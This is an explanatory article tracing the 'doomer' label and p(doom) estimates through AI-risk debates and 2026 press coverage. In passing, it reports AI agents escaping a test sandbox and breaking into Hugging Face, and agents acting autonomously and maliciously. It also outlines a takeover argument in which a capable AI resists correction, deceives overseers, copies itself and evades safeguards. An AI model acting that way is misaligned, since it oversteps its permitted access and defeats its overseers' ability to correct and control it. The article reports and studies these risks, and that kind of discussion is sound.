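# The "doomer" label in AI debates: its meanings, p(doom) estimates, and whether they sort people into camps

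## Where the word "doomer" came from and what the AI debate is about

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), a "doomer" is someone who thinks AI is likely to cause a catastrophe, or likely enough to do so that action is needed. Critics often use the label as an insult, and people disagree about whom it covers. People often pair it with p(doom), the probability that a person assigns to such a catastrophe. Both terms predate the current AI boom, and their first users mostly meant something else by them.

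Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, though definitions vary between surveys. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual work. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers or users intend. The problem exists because developers train modern systems on examples and rewards instead of writing out their behaviour rule by rule. A system may pass its tests and still behave differently in situations the testers never tried.

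An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. *Existential Risks*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives the standard definition of an existential risk as one that might wipe out humanity or ruin the potential of intelligent life from Earth. On this definition, a disaster that kills billions need not be existential if the survivors recover. An AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over the world against human wishes, could be existential even if nobody died. *Disambiguating Doom*, an early post on LessWrong, the web forum where much of this argument developed, lists "gigadeath" (billions of deaths), human extinction and the loss of much of the future's value as separate things "doom" might mean.

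### How AI could escape human control

The argument, roughly, starts with AI companies trying to build systems that outperform people and work for long stretches without supervision. Such a system could end up with a goal slightly different from the one its makers intended. Staying switched on and keeping access to computers and money helps with almost any goal, so a capable enough system has grounds to resist correction. If a weak system resisted, it would fail and engineers would repair it, but one much more capable than its overseers might deceive them, copy itself and evade safeguards, which are all among the researchers' fears in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). If AI also helps to build better AI faster than people can follow, systems could become that capable before anyone has solved alignment. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and joined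 its board in September 2026, expects that people who build superintelligence without better alignment will "permanently lose control of it". The main reason for doubt is that nobody has yet built such a system. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control. AI would first have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions and resisting shutdown.

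That doubt is strong against claims about present systems but weaker against forecasts, and the argument is a forecast. Axios also mentions recent AI agents that acted autonomously and maliciously. Much therefore depends on how quickly AI improves. If it improves gradually, people will see small failures before large ones and can correct them. If it improves abruptly, the first serious failure may come from a system that people can no longer correct. In a long series of blog posts in late 2008, the economist Hanson and the AI theorist Yudkowsky debated whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own abilities very quickly, an event nicknamed "foom". Yudkowsky thought it could, and Hanson doubted it.

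### Oil, a cartoon and the climate

The word "doomer" was common in the 2000s on internet forums about peak oil, long before people used it in debates about AI. Peak oil is the idea that world oil production would soon reach a maximum and then fall for good. Matt Savinar ran one of the movement's best-known websites, Life After the Oil Crash. In Peak Oil Debunked's *Confessions of an Ex-Doomer* (2006), a writer who signed himself Doctor Doom described how reading the site affected him and how he got over it.

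In Doctor Doom's retelling, Savinar argued that oil output would begin to shrink long before the oil ran out. Building wind farms, reactors and electric cars takes energy, and a world already short of oil would have none to spare. No alternative could supply enough power anyway, he argued, and because modern farming depends on fossil fuels, billions of people would starve or die in wars over what remained. Doctor Doom fell into "a black despair", then started checking the steps of the argument. He concluded that rich countries waste so much energy that they could cut back without anyone starving. Car factories could build efficient cars instead of the wasteful ones they were already building, and several energy sources together might supply enough power, though no single one could.

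He also noticed two types of doomer: "fatalists", who thought nothing could be done, and "powerdowners", whose plan was to wind industrial civilisation down to a sustainable, largely agrarian level. He found them hard to tell apart because both thought the end of modern life was inevitable. Another critic, writing on the blog Bountiful Energy (2010), likewise complained that oil doomers believed collapse was "absolutely inevitable".

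The word already had two senses. A doomer could be someone who predicted collapse or someone who had given up, and many who predicted collapse had not given up. Bull (2009), in *Meet The Doomers*, relayed a Toronto Star report about two survivalists preparing for life after oil. Schneider-Mayerson, in *Peak Oil*, a scholarly book on the movement, describes "peakists" who prepared for social breakdown and discussed their preparations at length online. Paul Chefurka, a Canadian who accepted the name doomer, told readers of his website to eat lower on the food chain and adapt their homes. These people no longer hoped to prevent the collapse, but they were working to live through it.

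Hemenway (2010) wrote in *The Origins of Peak Oil Doomerism* that many in the movement "chafe at the label of doomer", though he admitted that a lot of them did have an apocalyptic bent. When he published an article that predicted "merely" widespread unemployment and hardship, hundreds of readers wrote to call him a naive optimist and a cornucopian, meaning a believer in endless plenty. Doctor Doom's former companions also considered anyone who thought collapse was avoidable an optimist. Someone who predicted serious trouble short of collapse could therefore be called a doomer or an optimist, depending on the audience.

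The second sense took over through a cartoon character called the Doomer, who appeared on the anonymous message board 4chan in September 2018. Users there had been drawing variants of Wojak, a crudely sketched sad-faced man, and giving them names modelled on "boomer". The Doomer is in his twenties, wears a dark beanie and smokes. Unlike the peak-oil doomers, who stored food, he has "simply stopped trying". Kaitlyn Tiffany, writing about the meme in The Atlantic in 2020, described young men who had dropped friendships and relationships because they were sure the world was coming to an end.

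At about the same time, the word reached general readers through the climate change debate. In 2019 the novelist Jonathan Franzen published an essay in The New Yorker, "What if We Stopped Pretending?", arguing that people could no longer avert climate catastrophe, and commentary on the essay spread the term. *Deep Adaptation*, a self-published paper by the sustainability professor Jem Bendell, claimed that there was no chance of averting a near-term breakdown of civilisation and that people must prepare to live with it. By March 2020 readers had downloaded the paper more than half a million times, and the BBC described it as the closest thing to a manifesto for self-described "climate doomers".

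The climate scientist Michael Mann called Bendell's paper "pseudo-scientific nonsense". His larger objection was that doomism would lead people to the same inaction as outright denial of climate change. Someone who believes climate change can't be stopped has as little reason to cut emissions as someone who believes it isn't happening. But this objection applies only to people who think prevention is impossible, and the best-known public warnings about AI have been meant to get prevention started.

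### p(doom), and the first AI doomers

The notation in p(doom) comes from probability theory, where P(A) stands for the probability of an event A. Axios explains it as shorthand for a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. It has to be a guess because, as the explainer *What is "p(doom)"?* points out, humanity has never gone extinct, so there are no past cases to count the way an insurer counts house fires. People also differ over what counts as doom and by when it would have to happen.

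The earliest known use of "p(doom)" is in a LessWrong comment from May 2009, apparently by a programmer named Tim Tyler. He asked why "p(doom) has apparently been so consistently overestimated", referring to the end of the world from any cause. His examples included the Doomsday Clock, which scientists had kept close to midnight for half a century, and the astronomer Martin Rees, who had mentioned a probability of one in two in *Our Final Century*. Tyler's explanation was that "doom sells" and that some people want to play the hero and need a disaster to save the world from.

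For more than a decade the shorthand stayed mostly within AI research and the rationalist community, the circle around LessWrong whose members like to put probabilities on their beliefs. It spread in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4. By December, Business Insider's *What's your (p)doom?* (2023) called it a "morbid question making rounds in tech". In September 2026 a researcher's resignation post drew over 110 million views, and Axios reported that millions of people had just discovered that AI researchers routinely calculate the risk of human extinction.

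Nobody seems to have established who first called a person worried about AI a "doomer", but similar insults came earlier. Tyler wrote of "doom-sayers" in 2009, and another early LessWrong comment likens the Singularity Institute, the research organisation that Yudkowsky co-founded, to other "DOOM-mongering organisations". In *On being wrong about AI*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson complains of "some rationalist AI doomers" who were ridiculing him on Twitter over a podcast he recorded with Yudkowsky in 2009, in which he said he was radically uncertain how long superhuman AI would take. Aaronson does not explain the word, so he evidently expected his readers to know it.

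By March 2024 a general-interest magazine had used "A.I. doomer" as one of several names for the pessimists, along with "safetyist" and "decelerationist". The term most likely arrived in 2022 or 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 brought the argument a much larger audience. That date is inferred from when the argument grew, and an earlier use may well turn up. It is equally unclear whether the first people to use it were thinking of oil, the cartoon or the climate, or just added "-er" to the "doom" in p(doom).

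### The 2023 Statement on AI Risk

For years, many of the best-known people worried about AI did not work in the field. *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, a New Yorker profile of Bostrom, reports that Elon Musk and Bill Gates had recommended his book on the subject. It also observes that the people who said AI was not a problem tended to work in AI. Many prominent AI researchers considered Bostrom's basic views implausible, or a distraction from the technology's nearer benefits and moral dilemmas.

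By the end of May 2023 that description no longer held. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped found the current approach to AI, left Google that month so he could speak freely about the risk. According to Fortune (2026), he had believed general AI was decades away but was now lowering that estimate. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, whose signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

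The statement made news because of who signed it. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, signed. So did Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the heads of the companies building the most advanced systems. Other signatories included Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University, the congressman Ted Lieu and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben. Fortune (2023) reported over 300 signatories that day. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the organisers called them a "historic coalition" of experts.

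The organisers deliberately kept the text short. They wrote that people could find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that they hoped to create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared that concern. A researcher who had worried in private would learn that others were worried too, and would know that everyone else had learned this. Vincent's *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* quotes the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, as saying the public "deserves to know what the stakes are".

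The May statement gives no probability, no date and no account of how extinction would come about, so someone who put the chance at one percent could sign it next to someone who put it at ninety. It also calls for no specific policy, whereas a letter that Musk and many others had signed two months earlier demanded a pause in AI development.

The Los Angeles Times (2023) asked on the same day whether the warning was a marketing ploy, a suspicion similar to Tyler's about doom-sayers in 2009. This is somewhat plausible for executives, who may profit when the public thinks their product is immensely powerful. It is much less plausible for Hinton, who had just left his job at Google, or for professors with nothing to sell.

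## How journalists, politicians and companies use the label

By early 2024 Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who backs technology start-ups, was one of the most prominent people calling others AI "doomers". His widely read 2023 blog post, "Why AI Will Save the World", argued that earlier waves of automation had created more jobs than they eliminated and that fears of existential risk were overblown, according to Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026). He also wrote a "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" and promoted effective accelerationism, or e/acc, the view that companies should build AI as fast as they can and without limits. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2024) describes him as predicting a techno-utopia "with equal certainty" to the people he calls doomers, though it also quotes the 2023 Statement on AI Risk, whose signatories did not claim that disaster was certain.

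Commentators also used the word to explain why OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Thinking Data & AI Ethics* describes two camps: "AI boomers", who are eager to hasten the technology's benefits, and "AI doomers", who worry that it could threaten humanity's survival. By this definition, a person with that worry is a doomer even if they don't think catastrophe is certain. In March 2024, Andrew Marantz's New Yorker article "Among the A.I. Doomsayers" introduced general readers to the Bay Area circle of worried researchers.

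### Jobs, data centres and "doom marketing"

In 2025 and the first half of 2026, stories about AI "doom" were often about unemployment. In August 2025 Fortune (2025) opened an article on Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, with "the doomers versus the optimists" and "the Nvidia camp and the Anthropic camp". The article's example of Amodei's gloom was a prediction that AI would wipe out half of all white-collar jobs. (Amodei's prediction was about entry-level white-collar jobs only.)

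Amodei and Huang were still at odds in June 2026. By then critics were calling Amodei's predictions marketing, according to The News International's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei fires back at AI ‘doom marketing’ critics* (2026). Huang called the jobs forecast "ridiculous" and said that chief executives who make such claims have a "God complex". Amodei replied that "no doom is coming, but this is something we should see coming". At about the same time he was forecasting unemployment of 10 to 20 percent, which would be terrible for many people but is not an existential catastrophe. Readers would not learn from these stories how likely he thinks extinction is.

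Amodei had also used the word against other people, telling readers of his January 2026 essay "The Adolescence of Technology" to "avoid doomerism". He partly meant thinking about AI risk "in a quasi-religious way". The blogger thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, objected that Amodei was using the word as a slur against anyone much more worried than he was. Within eight months, news agencies were listing Amodei among the doomers.

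In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker said on the All-In podcast and on X that Amodei's warnings had helped to fuel a public backlash against AI in the United States, particularly against data centres. He thought Amodei had "lost the argument" over regulation and should be "a more positive advocate for his own industry". Amodei replied on X on 15 August, and the Indian Express (2026) presented his reply as an attempt to show that he is not an "AI doomsayer".

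Amodei denied that his messaging had been "disproportionately negative" and said he had given risks and benefits about equal weight. He blamed the backlash on a lack of trust, saying that ordinary people always suspect companies and governments of finding new ways to cheat them. He wrote that the fair criticism was that AI companies had not yet delivered the benefits they promised. He also said Baker was offering "a false choice" between spreading AI widely without regulation and using regulation to concentrate it in a few hands.

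David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, replied two days later that Amodei had not addressed Baker's account of what he had said. He added that governments often regulate because rich industry groups have persuaded them to write the rules those groups want. Fidji Simo, an adviser to OpenAI, said she disagreed with Amodei "on most things" but agreed that people would be won over only when AI actually cured cancer.

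The newspaper's account of this exchange contains no probabilities, and the two men were partly addressing different questions. Baker's claim was about the effect of the warnings. It could be true even if Amodei had spent half his time on benefits, since frightening predictions tend to spread further than hopeful ones. Testing it would require finding out what opponents of data centres had heard and whether it had changed their minds. Amodei's claim about balance doesn't reveal his p(doom) either, since a speaker could devote half of every speech to curing diseases and still think catastrophe more likely than not.

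### The September 2026 episode

On 8 September Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that he had been at Anthropic for only four months. In posts quoted in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" and that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He said that this was "not a marketing stunt" and that senior people toned down their fears when speaking to the press. He also said he was optimistic that companies could coordinate. He gave no probability, and "could" is compatible with almost any probability above zero.

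His colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads a team that looks for weaknesses in Anthropic's alignment work, agreed that AI could kill all humans and put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He added that the risk from present models was low and that he was worried about superintelligence arising from AI systems that improve themselves. Anthropic's official assessment was also "low", though the company had raised it from "very low" the month before.

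Retellings could easily lose the condition and the date. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* reports Hubinger's figure correctly in the body, but the summary at the top has "this decade" instead of "within the next decade", which makes the deadline about six years earlier. The article also uses "AI doomers", without quotation marks, for people who have long worried that AI agents might do something dangerous while pursuing goals that humans set.

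Others in the field supported Coxon. Paul Christiano said he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, 10 September 2026). Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, but called Anthropic a "more responsible player" than others.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly. He acknowledged that Anthropic's earlier warnings had brought accusations of "hype, 'doomerism', or regulatory capture", but he went further in this essay than those warnings had. One of his reasons was that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors. Another was that in July, OpenAI agents undergoing a security test had escaped their isolated environment and broken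 into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

His plan had three steps:

- Each leading AI company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have.
- AI companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
- Governments would try to extend the arrangement to other countries, including authoritarian ones.

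He did not ask anyone to stop training models. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he thought that even an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. The paper also reports his warning about a nearer, smaller danger, that misaligned agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage within six to twelve months.

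Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to let outside evaluators into OpenAI. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay pointed in the right direction, though the details needed work. According to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. Altman committed to the first step, and Musk did not mention any policy. A syndicated report on NDTV nevertheless described the essay as "sparking a debate over AI 'doomerism'", in a story largely about what Amodei, Altman and Musk had said.

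Donald Trump responded on Sunday, during a visit to Ireland, by blaming "negative forces" for "bringing up things that won't happen", according to Hindustan Times' *Trump slams AI critics after Anthropic CEO, OpenAI chief raise alarm*. He gave no number, but "won't happen" amounts to a probability of roughly zero.

Huang told CBS News in an interview about a week later that there was "zero percent chance" of the world ending in 2030. The people spreading such fears "must be doing it for ulterior reasons", he said, according to Mint's *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang rejects ‘AI will end the world’ claim*, though he admitted he didn't know what those reasons were. His figure contradicts Coxon's date but doesn't strictly contradict Hubinger's estimate, because most of Hubinger's ten years fall after 2030. Huang presumably rejects that estimate too, but he and Hubinger were answering different questions.

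On 1 October Fortune published an interview with Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) quotes him calling Amodei "completely deluded" and, later, "crazy". LeCun blamed the Hugging Face attack on badly designed test environments and said the agents had done what people asked. A day later, *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei’s AI warnings at the White House* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Huang had challenged Amodei in person at a White House gathering. Huang also led a push there to rename AI "super intelligence".

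### Whom the press puts on each side

On 15 September, three days after Amodei's essay, Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026) introduced the debate as a contest between Amodei, who warns that AI could wipe out humanity, and Huang, who calls that nonsense. The news agency AFP issued its own guide the same day, which Hong Kong's The Standard ran as *Doomers and boosters*. AFP's doomers are Amodei, Hinton, Bengio, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the physicist Max Tegmark, whose institute organised the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. Its accelerationists are Andreessen, Sacks, Huang and Garry Tan, who runs the start-up incubator Y Combinator. The guide mentions LeCun alongside them because he dismisses the warnings. It puts OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon in a "cautious middle".

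AFP gives no probability for anyone, not even Amodei, who has elsewhere put the chance of a very bad outcome at 25 percent. It says Yudkowsky has argued for two decades that a sufficiently powerful AI "would wipe out humanity", and groups him with Amodei, who runs a company that builds advanced AI and expects the technology to cure most major diseases. AFP places Altman's company, OpenAI, in the middle, although Altman had just endorsed the slowdown and had signed the 2023 extinction statement. Its reason is that OpenAI talks about danger while speeding up development and courting the White House.

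Africanews' *Egyptians speak on the future of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) carries the same AFP text under the headings "The doomers", "Build, build, build" and "Proceeding with caution". Only the first heading uses a name that the group's opponents use as an insult. Euronews translated the term differently across its versions of the headline. The French version has "alarmistes", the Portuguese has "céticos", meaning sceptics, and the German keeps "Doomer". An alarmist exaggerates a danger and a sceptic doubts a claim, so French and Portuguese readers got different ideas of what Amodei's side believes.

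Other guides from that month group people differently. Texas Public Radio reported on 26 September that rival factions use "AI Doomers" as a derisive name for effective altruists, whose movement began with global poverty and now devotes much of its attention to catastrophic risks. It puts Hinton, one of AFP's leading doomers, in a separate group, the "safetyists", so he might not count as a doomer in this usage. It describes Amodei as someone people consider close to effective altruism, though he has denied being an adherent.

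A New York Times guide, reprinted in Business Standard as *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington*, sorts people by the policy they favour. It puts Amodei under "slow down", Altman and Musk under "shifted", and Hassabis "in the middle". The guide mentions Musk's long-standing estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will go bad, but this does not visibly affect where it places him. It lists him as having shifted because he founded his own AI company and helped to elect Trump, then backed Amodei's call.

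The broadest and most hostile use of the label is in The Dossier's *AI Doomers Don’t Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It*, which describes one camp of committed Bay Area ideologues and a second, "much more corporate" camp represented by Anthropic and Amodei. The writer believes both camps are united by the belief that they should be in charge. On this account, whether someone counts as a doomer hardly depends on their estimate of the risk or on whether they want to halt AI or sell it.

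In 2023, calling the head of a leading AI company a "doomer" would have been odd, even though several such leaders had signed the extinction statement. At OpenAI that year, the word referred to the people who tried to remove the chief executive. Usage changed partly because company leaders began asking for a slowdown. Some AI company co-founders and employees had already signed a letter in July 2026 urging the US government to coordinate one. Politics also contributed to the change. After Coxon resigned, a Defense Department post read "Americanism, not effective altruism", and by then anyone who asked for restraint was disagreeing with the president.

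### Are the warnings marketing?

People who dismiss the warnings as self-serving disagree about what the companies stand to gain. One theory is that the warnings advertise the product, because software powerful enough to kill everyone must also be able to do office work. The Dossier's writer links the warnings to Anthropic's stock market flotation, which reports valued at $2 trillion. A Quartz writer made a milder version of the point, that Amodei's January essay also read as "a positioning statement".

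Another theory, held by some AI ethics researchers, is that warnings about a hypothetical superintelligence draw attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased hiring software and mass surveillance. The most popular theory is regulatory capture, in which an industry gets the government to write rules that protect it from competitors. Sacks hinted at this in August, and Tan argues that small companies can't absorb the costs of safety regulation. Huang suspects that the companies want protection from lawsuits. "They're asking to be relieved of the laws we do have", he said, as quoted in Financial Express' *Scaring people is unnecessary*.

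The blogger Scott Alexander replied to most of these theories on 15 October in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He calls them all "clearly false" and gives three reasons.

He begins with experts who have no company to promote. He cites a large 2024 survey in which most of the researchers were academics and over half gave at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or something similarly bad. He also cites Hinton and Bengio. Some people gave up money to warn about AI. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Coxon probably gave up millions too.

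Alexander overstates this a little. He says that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton worked for Google until he resigned. Paul Christiano, whom he lists among those who left the industry, had joined OpenAI's board the month before. A survey of mostly academics also can't show that company staff are no more alarmed than everyone else. But Alexander only needs to show that many people with nothing to sell are worried, because then a wish to sell things can't be the main explanation for the worry.

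His second reason is that the executives were worried before they had companies. Amodei took part in a long discussion of AI risk with Yudkowsky and others in October 2013, when he did not work in technology. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he hoped rival AI organisations could be made to cooperate on safety. That year he also hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI laboratories to avoid an arms race. Hedley later recalled that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept coming back to how to raise more money. In 2015, the year OpenAI was founded, Altman wrote in an essay that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

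This is good evidence that Amodei means what he says, because he is very unlikely to have taken up the subject in 2013 to help a share sale in 2026. LeCun's criticism that Amodei is deluded also implies that Amodei believes his own warnings, so LeCun and Huang can't both be right about his motives.

Alexander's third reason is that plots like these would be "incredibly dumb". Independent evidence supports this. Axios reported on 10 September that AI companies were "in full panic" about public opinion and feared that both parties would rush to slow or stop AI before the election. LeCun called talk of extinction "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine", and Baker complained in August that the warnings were hurting the industry.

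Still, a warning about AI that frightens voters might please investors. On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed principles for AI legislation and described steps that Anthropic was taking voluntarily. The company would wait 14 days before using a new model to help build the next one, and would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post that draws on Reuters, Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news. The rise suggests that caution isn't always bad for business, though one morning's price is weak evidence and the shares had fallen below their initial price only a week before. The 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. The training delay looks like the bigger sacrifice, because six weeks is a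 long time in a race between AI companies.

Alexander's reply is a good answer to the claim that the executives are pretending, but a weaker one to the charge of regulatory capture, because people can sincerely fear a technology and also support rules that happen to suit them. The Dossier's writer grants that most doomers are "genuinely sincere" but still accuses them of wanting to be gatekeepers. Testing that accusation requires looking at the rules they propose.

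Amodei's first step would apply to companies at the frontier, including his own, so it doesn't fit Tan's complaint about small firms. His second step deserves more suspicion, because an agreement among the leading companies to limit how fast they improve their models might also preserve their lead. Competition law exists partly to prevent such agreements, and Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. So Huang has a point about companies wanting relief from existing laws, although he was talking about liability. But Huang has a commercial interest too, since a slowdown would hurt his chip sales, and anyone who ignores Amodei's warnings on those grounds should also ignore Huang's estimate of zero percent.

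## What "doomer" is taken to mean, and whether the word should be used

The newspaper guides of September 2026 disagreed about who the doomers were, partly because their writers meant different things by the word. Four meanings are common. A doomer is someone who:

1. thinks an AI catastrophe is plausible enough to justify costly prevention;
2. thinks an AI catastrophe is more likely than not;
3. thinks an AI catastrophe is practically certain, or has given up on preventing it;
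4. wants AI development slowed or stopped.

The list mixes forecasts with a policy, so a person can easily fit one definition and fail another.

### Who uses each definition

AISafety.info's *What is an "AI doomer"?*, an entry on a reference site run by specialists and volunteers, describes three views that can get someone called a doomer. The mildest is that the chance of AI wiping out humanity is high enough to deserve attention and some sacrifices to reduce it. The entry attributes this view to many researchers, engineers and heads of AI labs, and cites the 2023 Statement on AI Risk as an example. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, a newsletter post that opens an MIT Technology Review article, uses the word about as broadly, for a community that believes AI "could get so good it could be bad" for humanity. Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis both signed the statement, so they are doomers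 by this standard, although the press usually puts them somewhere in the middle.

This definition sets no minimum probability, because whether prevention is worth its cost depends on how bad the disaster would be as well as how likely it is. Suppose someone thinks a certain regulation would cut the chance of human extinction from 5 percent to 4.5 percent. With about eight billion people alive, that reduction would save 40 million lives on average. This person could support quite expensive rules while believing that humanity will very probably survive.

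AISafety.info's next view is that extinction is "highly probable". People who hold it think we will probably fail to avoid extinction but should still try. "Probably fail" implies a figure above 50 percent, though some people in the field reserve "doomer" for those at 80 percent or higher. That threshold would exclude Liron Shapira, who hosts a podcast called Doom Debates and calls himself a doomer, but gives a figure of about 50 percent in *What Dario Amodei Misses In "The Adolescence of Technology"*. It would also exclude his guest on that episode, Harlan Stewart, who works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and gives a figure of 75 percent.

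In Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, one sense of "doomerism" is the belief that doom is inevitable, which he calls "both a false and self-fulfilling" belief. In August 2025, The Atlantic's *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* used the word for a wider group but reported that the group's members were moving towards "a sort of fatalism". AISafety.info lists the view that extinction is inevitable and not worth trying to prevent as one meaning, but describes that view as uncommon among people worried about AI. This meaning is more familiar in arguments about the climate.

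Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, uses the word in roughly the policy sense. His doomers are a coalition that lobbies for regulation to slow or halt AI research, and he names the Center for AI Safety and Pause AI among its organisations. He adds that most of the coalition considers a complete halt desirable but impractical. David Sacks used the word similarly when he blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' bad opinion of AI (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). His phrase describes a lobby more than a belief, since an industrial complex is a set of organisations with interests.

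Landau-Taylor doesn't apply the label strictly by policy, though. He leaves out Hollywood unions and campaigners against misinformation, who also want limits on AI, because they don't fear extinction. He also cites Anthropic, which builds some of the most advanced AI systems, as an example of the doomers' growing power. He uses the word for a network of people who share donors, friends and a fear of extinction, whether or not they agree about slowing AI down. One reader objected in a reply that he wrote as though there were a single doomer movement.

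Other people also use the word for the circle around MIRI. Some of them also mean a set of beliefs: that catastrophe is likely, that AI will go from harmless to extremely dangerous with little warning, and that advanced systems will pursue goals in a highly rational way. Lists of this circle have sometimes included Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, whose public estimate in September 2026 was only "more than 10 percent" within a decade, so membership is a poor guide to someone's p(doom).

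Critics sometimes also take "doomer" to mean someone who expects AGI soon. After GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025, Sacks said that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", which makes sense only if doomers were committed to short timelines. The Berkeley professor Stuart Russell told Obsolete that the doomers' case "isn't about imminence". Most of the 20 people interviewed for the Obsolete article had lengthened their timelines slightly over the previous year but were about as worried as before. Even Landau-Taylor, who thinks there is no good argument for any particular date, grants that the movement's leading thinkers are not strongly attached to short timelines.

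### Eliezer Yudkowsky and the four definitions

Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, is probably the best-known person called a "doomer". A September 2025 New York Times profile, excerpted by Currier (2025), begins with the reporter recalling that Yudkowsky once gave a 99.5 percent chance that AI would kill the reporter. That month, Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

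The book presents a strong version of the argument that people would lose control of a superintelligence. It argues that current methods give people very little ability to choose such an AI's goals, and that most of the goals it could have would lead to human extinction.

In *Are you just pessimistic?*, a page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares respond to some readers' argument that a sensible person should settle on a middling probability because there are hopeful stories about AI as well as frightening ones. They point out that someone could write hundreds of stories in which, two hundred years from now, exactly eight whales exist and all of them are purple. The stories wouldn't make that outcome more likely, because it is so specific that it would happen only if someone powerful were trying to bring it about. Yudkowsky and Soares think a future in which superintelligent AI treats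 humans well is specific in the same way.

The comparison is less convincing than it looks, because nobody is trying to produce purple whales, whereas thousands of people are trying to produce AI that treats humans well. The outcome depends on whether those people can get their own aims into the system they are building. Yudkowsky and Soares think they can't with present methods, and that claim needs its own evidence. The comparison does show that counting stories is a bad way to estimate a probability.

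Yudkowsky clearly fits the definition that requires a catastrophe to be more likely than not, and he also fits the policy definition. Jon Bateman, who interviewed Soares for a Carnegie Endowment podcast, describes the demand as a binding international freeze on most advanced AI research.

It is less clear whether Yudkowsky is a fatalist. On 1 April 2022 he announced, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity", since humanity wasn't going to solve the alignment problem "or even try very hard". *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of the book, begins with this announcement. Someone who had read only that post, or only the 99.5 percent figure, could reasonably conclude that he had given up. In 2025, Soares similarly told The Atlantic that "we've run out of time" to put adequate technical safeguards in place.

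But Soares was talking about safeguards, and he and Yudkowsky don't sound like the cartoon Doomer, who has stopped trying. They want people to stop building the AI that would need those safeguards. On the book's website, they write that humanity has "the ability to hit the brakes" and that this could be enough to put it on a good path. They also think people could eventually build superintelligence safely, given a lot more time.

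Stewart expressed this kind of hope to Shapira while giving very high estimates. He put the overall chance that superintelligent AI kills everyone at sixty to ninety percent, then chose seventy-five when Shapira pressed him for a single figure. He said the chance of disaster would probably be over ninety percent if someone built it with current techniques. Most of his optimism came from the possibility that people won't build it. He said he "would just be relaxing" if he thought doom was inevitable.

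It isn't clear whether Yudkowsky's 99.5 percent already allows for the chance of a halt. If it does, he is practically certain of catastrophe but campaigns against it anyway. He then fits only half of the definition about certainty, because he hasn't given up, and he is a poor example of a "doomer" in the sense of a fatalist.

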